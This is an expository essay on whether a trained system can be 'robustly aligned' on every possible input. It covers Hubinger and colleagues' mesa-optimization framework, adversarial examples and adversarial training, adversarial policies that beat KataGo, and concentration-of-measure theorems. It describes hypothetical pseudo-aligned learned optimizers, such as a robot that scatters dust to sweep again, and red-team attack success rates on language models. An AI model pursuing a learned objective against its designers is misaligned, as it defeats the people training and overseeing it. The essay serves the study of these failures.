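# Adversarial inputs and whether a learned system can be aligned on every possible input

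## Training objectives, learned objectives and the argument from adversarial inputs

Engineers train a machine learning system instead of writing out its behaviour by hand. They choose a criterion for good performance, such as the share of photographs the system labels correctly, and run an algorithm that adjusts the system until it does well by that criterion on a set of examples. A system that does well on every training example can still do badly, by the same criterion, on an input that training did not contain. People have found such failures in many kinds of system by searching for adversarial inputs, which are inputs chosen because the system fails on them. If a determined search will always find one, then no real system agrees with its criterion on every possible input, and no real system meets a definition of alignment that requires such agreement. The definitions discussed here date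 from 2019 and rest on a particular picture of what training does.

### What training selects

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs the network on data, scores its outputs by a chosen criterion, called the *training objective*, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the score. After many rounds, the engineers keep the resulting network.

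The training data are finite, and the score depends almost entirely on the network's outputs. Engineers sometimes add a mild preference about the network's internals, such as a penalty on large parameters, but this constrains them only loosely. Two networks that give the same outputs on the training data therefore get nearly the same score, even if they compute those outputs in very different ways and would respond very differently to other inputs.

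Networks can differ internally in whether they pursue an objective at all. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers aren't optimizers either. A network could, however, run a planning algorithm that predicts the results of several plans and picks the one with the best predicted result. If training produces such a network, the network is a *learned optimizer*, and the criterion it uses in its search is its *learned objective*. The paper calls these a "mesa-optimizer" and a "mesa-objective", from the Greek for "below", because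 the network is an optimizer one level beneath the training algorithm.

Hubinger and colleagues use a maze to illustrate why training might produce a system that runs its own search. A list of every turn through one long maze takes many words, while a general procedure for solving any maze is short, so a training process biased towards compact solutions may arrive at the procedure. Search also copes better with variety, since it can work out an answer for a situation that no stored rule fits. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger guessed that most systems of the time did not run such a search, and added that nobody could look inside them well enough to know.

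Where a learned optimizer does arise, its relation to training fits in two lines. Write θ for the parameters and π for a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an output to each input. On the simplifying assumption that the system finds the best policy by its own lights,

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_training(π_θ)], where

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_learned(π | θ)].

The first line describes training, which picks the parameters whose policy scores best on average by the training objective. The second line describes the system's search, which, given those parameters, picks the policy that scores best on average by the learned objective. O_learned does not appear in the first line, so the learned objective affects the outcome of training only through the policy it produces on the training data.

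### A robot that sweeps

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a cleaning robot. Suppose the engineers reward clean floors, and training yields a robot whose learned objective is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. In the training rooms, every sweep leaves the floor cleaner, so the robot earns excellent scores. Later, in somebody's house, it has the chance to tip the dust back out, and it does so because it can then sweep the floor again.

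The robot sweeps as well as ever and plans competently, but its plan serves an objective that no longer coincides with clean floors. This differs from the case of a robot that merely gets stuck in an unfamiliar doorway.

This problem also differs from that of a badly chosen reward. If the engineers had rewarded the robot for each sweep, scattering dust would score well on the training objective too, and the fault would be theirs. Researchers call the match between the training objective and what the designers want *outer alignment*, and the match between the learned objective and the training objective *inner alignment*. The argument from adversarial inputs concerns only inner alignment, so it applies even when the training objective is exactly right.

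More training data would expose the sweeping robot's objective if the data included rooms where it could tip out its dust. But training can fail to distinguish two objectives even when the data shows which one is rewarded. In another of the paper's examples, the reward is for turning on a lamp, which lights ten seconds after a button is pressed and can't be turned on any other way. A careful observer could tell that the reward is for the light because it arrives with the light, not with the press. Yet a system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. Because their outputs are identical, training that scores outputs can't favor one system over the other.

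### Robust alignment and pseudo-alignment

The 2019 paper classifies learned optimizers by how widely their objectives agree with the training objective, which it calls the "base objective". It reserves the term "robustly aligned" for "mesa-optimizers with mesa-objectives that robustly agree with the base objective across distributions". Pseudo-aligned systems have learned objectives that "agree with the base objective on past training data, but not robustly" on possible future data, whether in testing, deployment or further training. A glossary that Hubinger and colleagues published alongside the paper defines a pseudo-aligned system as one that appears aligned on the training data but is not robustly aligned. On that wording, a learned optimizer whose objective matches the training objective throughout training must be either robustly aligned or pseudo-aligned, with no third class for systems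 that are nearly robust.

The paper's example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The training objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A rival objective gives 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise. In every training maze the two give the same score. Now put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it reliably goes to the door, the paper counts that as robust alignment; if it reliably goes to the red objects, as pseudo-alignment. (It may also just get lost, which is a failure of competence.)

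Much depends on the phrase "across distributions". A distribution is an assignment of probabilities to inputs: the red-door mazes come from one distribution and the blue-door mazes from another. The definition does not say how many distributions the agreement has to cover. Suppose it means all of them. Let d(x) stand for the amount by which the two objectives disagree on input x, so that d(x) is zero where they agree and positive where they do not. Under a distribution D, which gives input x the probability D(x), the average disagreement is

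the sum over all x of D(x) · d(x).

A distribution can put all its probability on a single input x, and the average under that distribution is d(x). So the average can be zero under every distribution only if d(x) is zero for every x. The converse also holds, because objectives that agree on each input agree on any mixture of inputs, so agreement across all distributions is the same condition as agreement on every possible input.

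Parts of the literature suggest this strict reading. Hubinger and colleagues write that for a pseudo-aligned system "there will be environments" in which the objectives diverge, and they set no minimum on how many or how common these must be. In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan asked why engineers could not just train on the distribution they meant to deploy on. Hubinger answered that the world keeps changing, and that even a system that keeps learning in use has trained only on earlier data when it meets a new data point. All the previous training is then a training environment "of sorts", and the new point is a deployment environment. If one new data point can count as a change of environment, agreement across environments comes close to agreement on every data point. "Across distributions" could also be read more loosely, to cover only the conditions a system is at all likely to meet,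 but the argument from adversarial inputs needs the strict reading.

### Adversarial inputs

The best-known adversarial input is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy started from an image that a classifier labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They shifted every pixel value by the same tiny amount, up or down, depending on which direction they computed would raise the classifier's error. The picture still looks like a panda to a person, but the classifier labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. They explain that many small effects can add up to a large one. In a simple linear model with n input values and weights of average size m, shifting every value by ε in the worst direction moves the output by ε·m·n. With enough pixels, that total is large even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random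 noise of the same size changes the output far less, because its effects mostly cancel.

Lightly altered inputs like these are usually called "adversarial examples", but an *adversarial input* is any input that someone selects because the system fails on it, whether or not it is close to an ordinary one. A maze with a blue door and a red vase would qualify. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts that determine the right label, and only appeared to have learned them when tested on naturally occurring data. According to OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), defence is hard partly because it requires good outputs "for every possible input", whereas most systems work well on only a very small part of what they might encounter. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI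 Authority with Adversarial Examples*, still describe the problem as "largely unsolved" for leading models that interpret images.

### The argument

An image classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon is probably not a learned optimizer, so its error is not in itself a case of pseudo-alignment. But Hubinger and colleagues compare how training selects classifiers and learned optimizers. They point out that a finite set of labelled images fits many rules besides the one the programmers intended, just as a finite training environment fits many objectives besides the training objective. They also concede that in the special case where a network cannot represent the training objective exactly, its learned objective will contain some approximation error, so the system cannot be perfectly robustly aligned however well training goes.

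The argument from adversarial inputs extends that concession to every learned system. It has three premises:

1. Robust alignment requires the learned objective to agree with the training objective on every possible input.
2. Every finite learned system fails on some input.
3. If a system fails on an input, its learned objective disagrees with the training objective on that input.

Therefore no learned system is robustly aligned. Every learned optimizer that agrees with its training objective on past data is pseudo-aligned, so the distinction between robust alignment and pseudo-alignment does not divide these optimizers into two groups.

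"Finite" here means that the system has a limited number of parameters and was built with limited data and computation, which is true of anything anyone can build. A system fails on an input when it gives an output that counts as wrong under the training objective. According to premise 2, every system fails on at least one input, though that input can differ from system to system. Engineers who find the altered panda image can add it to the training data, and the retrained network may label it correctly, but premise 2 also applies to this new network because its parameters are different. Experiments on chosen inputs provide evidence about how far this cycle can go.

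Every learned optimizer fails on some input (premise 2), and the two objectives disagree on that input (premise 3). Robust alignment requires them to agree on every input (premise 1), so no learned optimizer is robustly aligned, regardless of how rare the input is or how much harm the failure would do.

The 2019 definitions were meant to pick out systems that competently pursue the wrong thing once conditions change, such as the robot that scatters dust. If the argument is sound, the same class also includes a robot that keeps floors clean in every house on earth and goes wrong only under one peculiar pattern of light that no house will ever contain. "Pseudo-aligned" would then be true of everything engineers might build, so they could no longer use it as a warning or use "robustly aligned" as a target.

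*An observation about Hubinger et al's framework for learned optimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also rejects robust alignment as impossible, but because a training objective scores whole systems while a learned objective scores a system's possible outputs. The post argues that this leaves it unclear what agreement between them could mean. The argument from adversarial inputs assumes that the two can be compared. It also assumes that the training objective has a definite value on every input, but *Outer vs inner misalignment* notes that there may be many reasonable ways to extend a reward function to conditions very different from those in training.

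## How trained systems fail on chosen inputs, and what adversarial training achieves

The evidence that every learned system fails on some inputs comes from repeated rounds of attack and defense. An attacker searches for inputs on which a trained system fails, a defender changes the system so that the search no longer finds any, and another attacker tries again. Researchers have done this with image classifiers for more than a decade, and more recently with Go-playing programs and language models.

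### Image classifiers

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny, computed changes to an image could make a deep neural network mislabel it. The altered panda image appeared a year later, along with a way to compute such changes in a single step. Researchers proposed many defences. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) recount in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that later tests broke most of them, often with attacks that already existed when the defence was published.

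Adversarial training has held up better. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the network's output f_θ(x) on an image x departs from the correct label y. Adversarial training puts a worst case inside that average:

minimize over θ: E over (x, y) from D of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here D is the distribution of labelled images, and S contains the changes an attacker may make. A common choice for S is every change δ that moves no pixel value by more than 8/255 of its full range, or about 3%. The images x + δ then make up the *perturbation set* of x. Mathematicians call this a minimax problem, because the engineer minimizes a quantity that an opponent is trying to maximize. In practice each round of training goes as follows:

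1. Take a training image and add a small random change from S.
2. Compute, for every pixel, whether raising its value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has moved further from its original value than S allows.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
6. Adjust θ to lower the loss on the altered image, keeping the original label.

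Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used the usual ten steps of 2/255 and estimated that this takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training. Ten such steps can move a pixel from any allowed value to any other, but they may not reach the worst image in the set. Schwinn and colleagues note that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard in most practical settings. Nobody knows an efficient method for it, so engineers use a bad case that the search can find.

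If the search for adversarial inputs is too weak, training against it may give no protection against stronger attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) measured this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, in networks trained against a basic single-step attack. The networks labelled 84.89% of ordinary test images correctly, but none after a stronger attack had altered the same images within the same limit.

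The stronger attack was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that serves as the standard test. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after the attack. The most-used benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as horses, ships and trucks. A public leaderboard, RobustBench, tracks results on it. The table gives RobustBench's figures as of April 2026 for changes of up to 8/255. It also includes the best ordinary classifier from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) and an estimate for people from a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues.

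| | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, leaderboard's reference network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training, best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Best ordinary classifier | 99.5% | – |
| People | – | about 90% |

The best entry is a network that Bartoldson's group published in 2024, so the record had stood for about two years. Robustness also came with lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared 98 adversarially trained networks with the best ordinary classifier and found them 12 points less accurate on average. The gap was 7.6 points against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

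Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. One network listed on RobustBench scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, above the record, until a different attack lowered its score to 73.10%.

The figures also depend heavily on the perturbation set. The single-step method proposed in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* achieved a robust accuracy of 76.14% against changes of up to 2/255, 42.43% at 8/255 and 25.89% at 10/255. Other changes fall outside such limits. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which shifts of hue and saturation, with brightness held fixed, reduced classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. Premise 2 is about every possible input, so even 100% accuracy within one perturbation set would not refute it.

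More computation helps, though slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data and fitted the resulting loss with a formula. For training data of perfect quality it reads

L(N, M) = A/N^α + B/M^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, M is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and M grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and E remains. Translated into accuracy, what remains is a ceiling of about 90%. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, by their estimate, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time.

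The same paper suggests that ceiling may reflect labels that no longer fit the altered images, rather than an unavoidable failure by networks on a tenth of them. When the researchers showed people the altered images, about 10% no longer matched their original labels. One picture of a horse had changed enough that people disagreed with the label "horse", but the benchmark still counted only that label as correct. If a label is supposed to record what a picture shows, a network that gives another answer for such an image has not clearly failed. The clearer failures are in the gap between the best network's 74% and the human 90%, which is about one test image in six.

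### Go programs

The argument from adversarial inputs is about learned optimizers. The closest well-studied case is a program that searches with a learned evaluation, rather than an image classifier. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, contains a neural network trained on games the program plays against itself. For any board position, the network estimates the chance of winning and assigns a probability to each possible next move. A search procedure uses these numbers to explore continuations, then picks a move that leads to positions with good estimates.

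The whole program therefore compares plans by a learned standard, much as an optimizer does under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Programmers wrote the search and training supplied only the evaluation, so it isn't a learned optimizer in the full sense. But it is convenient for testing the argument because the training objective is to win, and the rules determine who has won.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on data from its own turns. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict replies, but had no access to the network's parameters. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later versions, and then against versions with more search.

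The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers added a hand-written rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program. This one got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the ring. For most of such a game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

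More search did not prevent these losses. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where Wang's group estimates that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the patched version lost 95.7% of 1,052 games. Unpatched KataGo lost 72% of 50 games even at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. One likely reason is that the search uses the network's own estimates to choose which continuations to examine, so an error in those estimates can keep the search away from the moves that would reveal it.

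The adversary wins by exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than by being better at Go overall. It loses to human amateurs, and its training took about 14% of the computation that went into KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023 the adversary could not win one game in 50 against a new version that used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new versions, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different form of the same attack.

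Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, took up the question of whether a more determined defence would hold. They tested three:

- *Training on known positions.* They attacked later official versions of KataGo, from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on ring positions for longer.
- *Repeated rounds.* They trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and went through nine such rounds.
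- *A different network.* They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained this program from scratch.

Before any of these defences, the original ring attack beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. Afterwards the results were as follows:

| Defence | Wins for attacks known beforehand | Wins for newly trained attacks |
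|---|---|---|
| Training on known positions | 0% | 91% at 512 visits and 65% at 4,096 (December 2023 version); 56% at 65,536 (May 2024 version) |
| Repeated rounds | a few per cent | 81% at 512 visits; 42% at 65,536 |
| Different network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Each defence worked well against the attacks that existed when it was built, but new adversaries beat every one. The new attacks often needed little computation. The adversary that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computation spent on the program it beat.

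Most of the new attacks were again ring attacks, with a ring of a different size or a different arrangement of stones inside it. The exception was the 91% attack, which induces KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. A person who understands one ring can handle the others without much trouble, but the defended networks seem to have learned particular rings rather than the general idea. Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program trained that way only plays opponents that share its blind spots.

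The defences did help somewhat. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and its training had stopped making progress. In the repeated rounds, searching for new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as defending against known ones.

*ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a hybrid of the two network types, which did better. In 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the hybrid cut the original adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. But the adversary had not been trained against the hybrid, and all three defences above also looked good against adversaries that had not been trained against them.

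Results from other tasks are mixed. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker that became harder to exploit the longer it trained against itself. Opponents trained specifically to beat it earned about 1.0 units per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. They still made a profit, but the improvement suggests that Go programs may be unusually fragile. The pattern from Go recurs in a network that identifies errors in a quantum computer, described in *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Adversarial training cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a newly trained attacker then found a weakness elsewhere.

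### Language models

Failure is harder to define for language models than for classifiers, which fail when they give the wrong label. Schwinn and colleagues point out that people disagree about which replies are harmful, and that many replies fall somewhere between a refusal and a harmful answer. Researchers often use another language model to judge the replies, and some of these judges are barely better than chance. Developers also set different rules for their models, so a reply that counts as a failure on a benchmark may be one the developer meant to allow. Failure rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

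Attack success rates are safer to compare within one study than across studies. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports overall rates of 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% for the newer Claude Fable 5, and 8.19% for its update, Fable 5.1. Part of the difference between the two Fable models is due to Fable 5.1 answering more often. It answered 76.4% of matched test prompts, while Fable 5 answered 56.1%. A model can lower its failure rate by refusing more often, without getting better at recognizing which requests it should refuse.

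Making a model larger does not reliably make it more robust to adversarial inputs. Earlier work cited in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that larger image classifiers are generally more robust, but larger language models are not consistently so.

A persistent attacker may also succeed even when the average success rate is low. If each attempt had an independent 2.72% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.9728^100, or about 94%. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher, but premise 2 requires only one failure.

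### People

People may have adversarial inputs too, in which case failure on chosen inputs is not peculiar to artificial networks. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes an experiment in which people had only a short time to classify images that researchers had altered to mislead neural networks. The alterations made people err more often. This could have been because the altered images were harder to make out, so in another condition people had to choose between two wrong labels. The alterations made them more likely to choose the label the researchers had targeted, which poor image quality would not explain.

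Later experiments removed the time limit. According to a summary by Bartoldson and colleagues, images computed to fool ordinary networks mislead people only when they are rushed, but images computed to fool adversarially trained networks can mislead people who have extra time. The people with extra time are less clearly mistaken. Someone who misreads a picture at a glance and corrects the answer on a second look was wrong by their own standard. If people still see a different animal after a long look, the picture may have become one of that animal, as with the altered horse.

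These experiments do not measure how badly a direct search could mislead a person. Researchers cannot compute the most misleading changes for a brain as they can for a network, so they design images to mislead networks and test whether those images also mislead people. The experiments may well understate human weakness as a result. But they do not suggest that people and machines fail on the same inputs. A novice can learn to defend against the ring attack in Go from a short explanation, and none of the defended programs reached that level.

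### Failures found and failures that must exist

For nearly every system that researchers have seriously attacked, somebody has found an input on which it failed. Premise 2 also covers systems that nobody has attacked or built, so inferring it from these results requires induction. Not all the researchers closest to the evidence expect the pattern to continue. Tseng and colleagues think it may be possible to defend a Go program fully by training it against a large enough collection of attacks. Wang and colleagues find it plausible that much more adversarial training would make KataGo too resource-intensive to exploit.

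Even that success would not refute premise 2, which concerns whether a failure exists, not how hard it is to find. One adversary won 4% of games against the nine-round version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. If the researchers had stopped there, the program would have looked nearly safe at high levels of search, but another adversary won 42% of games at sixteen times as many visits. An unsuccessful search is weak evidence that no failure exists, unless it comes with a proof covering every input in the set, and such proofs exist only for limited sets.

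Showing that a failure must exist requires an argument that does not depend on finding one. Wang's group argues that KataGo must have weak spots somewhere because Go has around 10^172 possible positions, which puts perfect play computationally out of reach. That argument covers only one game, and a weak spot of this kind may be just a slightly inferior move that has no practical effect. A general version would have to apply to any learned system on any task of interest. The best-known attempts concern classifiers and start from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Under certain assumptions, almost every input in such a space is close to an error, even if errors are rare.

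## Theorems that place an error near almost every input

### Distance in high dimensions

An image with 10,000 pixel values is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, one for each value. Suppose a computer draws each value at random from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Statisticians call the result Gaussian data. A point's distance from the origin is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The squares average 1, so their sum is almost always close to 10,000, and the distance is close to 100.

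The distance the point lies along any one direction, chosen in advance, is a single draw from the standard bell curve, so it is rarely more than 2 or 3. About 95% of points therefore lie within a distance of 2 from a given flat boundary through the origin, even though nearly every point is about 100 from the origin itself. Similarly, almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator.

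Mathematicians call this *concentration of measure*, where "measure" here means probability. The *expansion* of a set by a distance e consists of every point within e of some member of the set. If the data are concentrated, any set that holds a fair share of the probability expands to hold nearly all of it, even when e is small compared with the typical distance between points.

The shape of the error set hardly matters because of isoperimetric inequalities, which identify the set of a given probability that gains the least probability when it expands to include nearby points. For Gaussian data, that set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A classifier with a given error rate therefore has the fewest inputs near an error when all its errors lie on one side of such a boundary. If the same errors were scattered in small pockets, more inputs would be near one.

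### The Gaussian calculation

Let m be the probability that a classifier gets a random input wrong, and let Φ(t) be the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below t. If all the errors lie behind a flat wall, the wall stands at a distance of −Φ⁻¹(m) from the origin, which is 2.33 for m = 1%. An input is within e of an error if it is behind the wall or less than e in front of it. Since every other arrangement of errors does at least as badly,

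P(some error lies within e) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + e).

| Error rate m | Distance at which at least 50% of inputs have an error nearby | Distance at which at least 99% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| One in a billion | 6.0 | 8.3 |

In 10,000 dimensions a typical input has length 100. With an error rate of 1%, an attacker can therefore turn half of all inputs into errors by moving them a distance of 2.33, about 2% of their length. Making errors ten million times rarer increases that distance only to 6.0, because the tail of a bell curve falls off so steeply that moving the error boundary slightly further out removes most of the probability beyond it. For the distance to reach 10, a tenth of an input's length, the error rate would have to be about one in 10²³.

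As with the altered panda image, random noise of the same size has far less effect. A change of length 2.33 in a random direction typically moves an input only about 0.02 closer to the wall.

### The same result for other data

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested this geometry on an artificial task. Their data lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network had to tell which sphere a point came from. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points. The researchers then searched for errors by moving points along the spheres, so that every altered point kept its original class. The nearest errors they found were on average 0.18 away from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that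 sphere were 1.25 apart.

"Adversarial Spheres" also proves a limit on every possible classifier for its task, which is to tell two concentric spheres apart. If a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, where p is at least half but less than 1, the average distance to its nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n in n dimensions. Trained networks of three designs all came close to this limit, so on this task the average distance can increase much only if the network makes fewer errors.

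In *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Dohmatob extended the result to a broad family of distributions. The theorem assumes that the inputs of a class satisfy a condition called Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality with noise level σ. Gaussian data and data spread evenly over a sphere both satisfy it. It also assumes that the classifier's error rate m on that class is above zero. Define the critical distance

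e₀ = σ · √(2 ln(1/m)).

If an attacker can move inputs by a distance e greater than the critical distance e₀, the classifier stays correct on at most a fraction exp(−(e − e₀)²/(2σ²)) of the class. With σ = 1, e₀ is 3.0 for an error rate of 1% and 6.4 for an error rate of one in a billion, close to the Gaussian figures.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) gives the most general version, which holds for any distribution. If the errors have total probability p, the share of inputs within distance e of an error is at least the smallest share that any set of probability p can cover after it is expanded by e. This is nearly true by definition. The hard part is finding how much sets expand under the real data distribution.

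Some theorems don't need the classifier to make errors at all. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, considered images whose n pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so that every image is a point in an n-dimensional cube. They assumed two things about some class of images:

- The probability density of the class never exceeds a number U. A class spread evenly over the whole cube would have U = 1, and a class packed into a small part of it has a much larger U.
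- The classifier gives that class's label to no more than half of the cube.

Take a random image from the class. The classifier either mislabels it or gives another label to some point within distance e, with a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−πe²) / (2πe).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects a misprint in the exponent of the original statement. The proof starts with the points that the classifier assigns to other classes. These fill at least half the cube, so by an isoperimetric inequality, the points within distance e of them fill all but at most a fraction exp(−πe²)/(2πe) of it. The probability that an image of the class falls in the remainder is at most U times the remainder's volume. For a class spread evenly over half the cube, U is 2, so at least 98.6% of its images are within distance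 1 of a point assigned to another class. By comparison, the cube's diagonal is 100 in 10,000 dimensions.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) considers pictures made by a generator, a function that turns d random Gaussian numbers into a picture. Suppose that moving the d numbers by a distance t never moves the picture by more than L·t. Then, for any classifier that gives no single label to more than half of the pictures, at least 83% of the pictures lie within 2L of one with a different label. A typical picture has a length of about √d once the data are normalized, so 2L is small by comparison when d is large.

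The same bound would apply to people classifying the images. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision withstands all small changes, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with many random inputs. In that case, the theorem would still be true but wouldn't apply to natural images.

### Why this does not prove premise 2

The theorems of Shafahi and Fawzi cover every classifier, even a perfect one, but they don't prove premise 2, that every finite learned system fails on some input. They are about nearby points with a different *label*, and a different label isn't always wrong. A perfect classifier changes its label exactly where the true class changes. If nearly every image of a cat lay close to an image of a dog, a perfect classifier would change its label near nearly every cat image, and all its labels would be right.

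The results of Gilmer's group and Dohmatob do concern wrong answers, but they assume an error rate above zero. When the error rate m is zero, Φ⁻¹(m) is minus infinity and the Gaussian bound is zero at every distance. The theorems show that if a system makes even rare errors, most inputs are close to one, but they can't show that a system makes any errors.

Gilmer's group trained a network that made no errors. It squares weighted sums of its inputs and adds the squares, so its boundary between the two classes is an ellipsoid, with one coefficient for each of the 500 dimensions. The network classifies every point on both spheres correctly if and only if all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on 50 million points, all the coefficients were in that range. This finite learned system has no failures on an infinite set of inputs, so premise 2 can't be true of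 every task.

The success was fragile, though. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on one million points, 325 of the coefficients were out of range. They estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰, too low for any random test to detect, but the network still had adversarial inputs. When they started from a perfect network and trained it further, they could find errors within 1,000 steps, because training improved the average score but made the worst case much worse. The task also suited this network unusually well because a sphere is a kind of ellipsoid, whereas nobody knows a comparable formula for recognizing a cat.

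A classifier can also make errors that have total probability zero. For example, it might mislabel only inputs that the data distribution never produces, such as certain patterns of static. The concentration theorems do not bound the distance to such errors, but every one of them would be a failure under premise 2.

### Whether real images are spread out

The theorems also need data that are well spread out, which photographs are not. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the images of a class occupy a tiny part of the cube and U is enormous. Shafahi's group illustrate this with handwritten digits. Replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels multiplies the number of dimensions by b², but U grows just enough to offset the increase. The images and the change needed to fool the best possible classifier both become b times as long. The group conclude that the spread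 of the data, rather than the number of dimensions, limits robustness, and they call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed".

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, identified a property that data must have for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose a classifier fails on at most a share δ of inputs when an attacker can move them by up to ε. Then at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its probability inside a region whose volume is at most C·exp(−nε), where C is the volume that the classifier assigns to the class. Malekzadeh Goradel's group call such a class *localized*. Small volumes are ordinary in high dimensions, so this condition is less extreme than it sounds. For example, limiting each of 3,072 pixel values to 90% of its range leaves about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of the full range's volume.

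Localization alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes might occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues prove that one exists if the regions of different classes are also at least 2ε apart, except for a small overlap. This classifier gives each region's label to everything within ε of that region. The result doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, because their bounds become vacuous for data packed so tightly. The proof doesn't show that training would find the classifier.

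Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization in photographs of seeds, photographs of food and computer-generated pictures. For each class, they estimated the volume of a box that contains all the images and is aligned with the main directions in which they vary. At 32 × 32 pixels, the box for an average class of seeds had the volume of a cube with sides of about 0.45. At 96 × 96 pixels, the sides were about 0.05. They had to make most of these images by flipping, rotating and cropping a few hundred originals, so the estimates may understate how widely the classes vary. With volumes this small, the lower bound on probability from Shafahi's theorem is negative and therefore uninformative.

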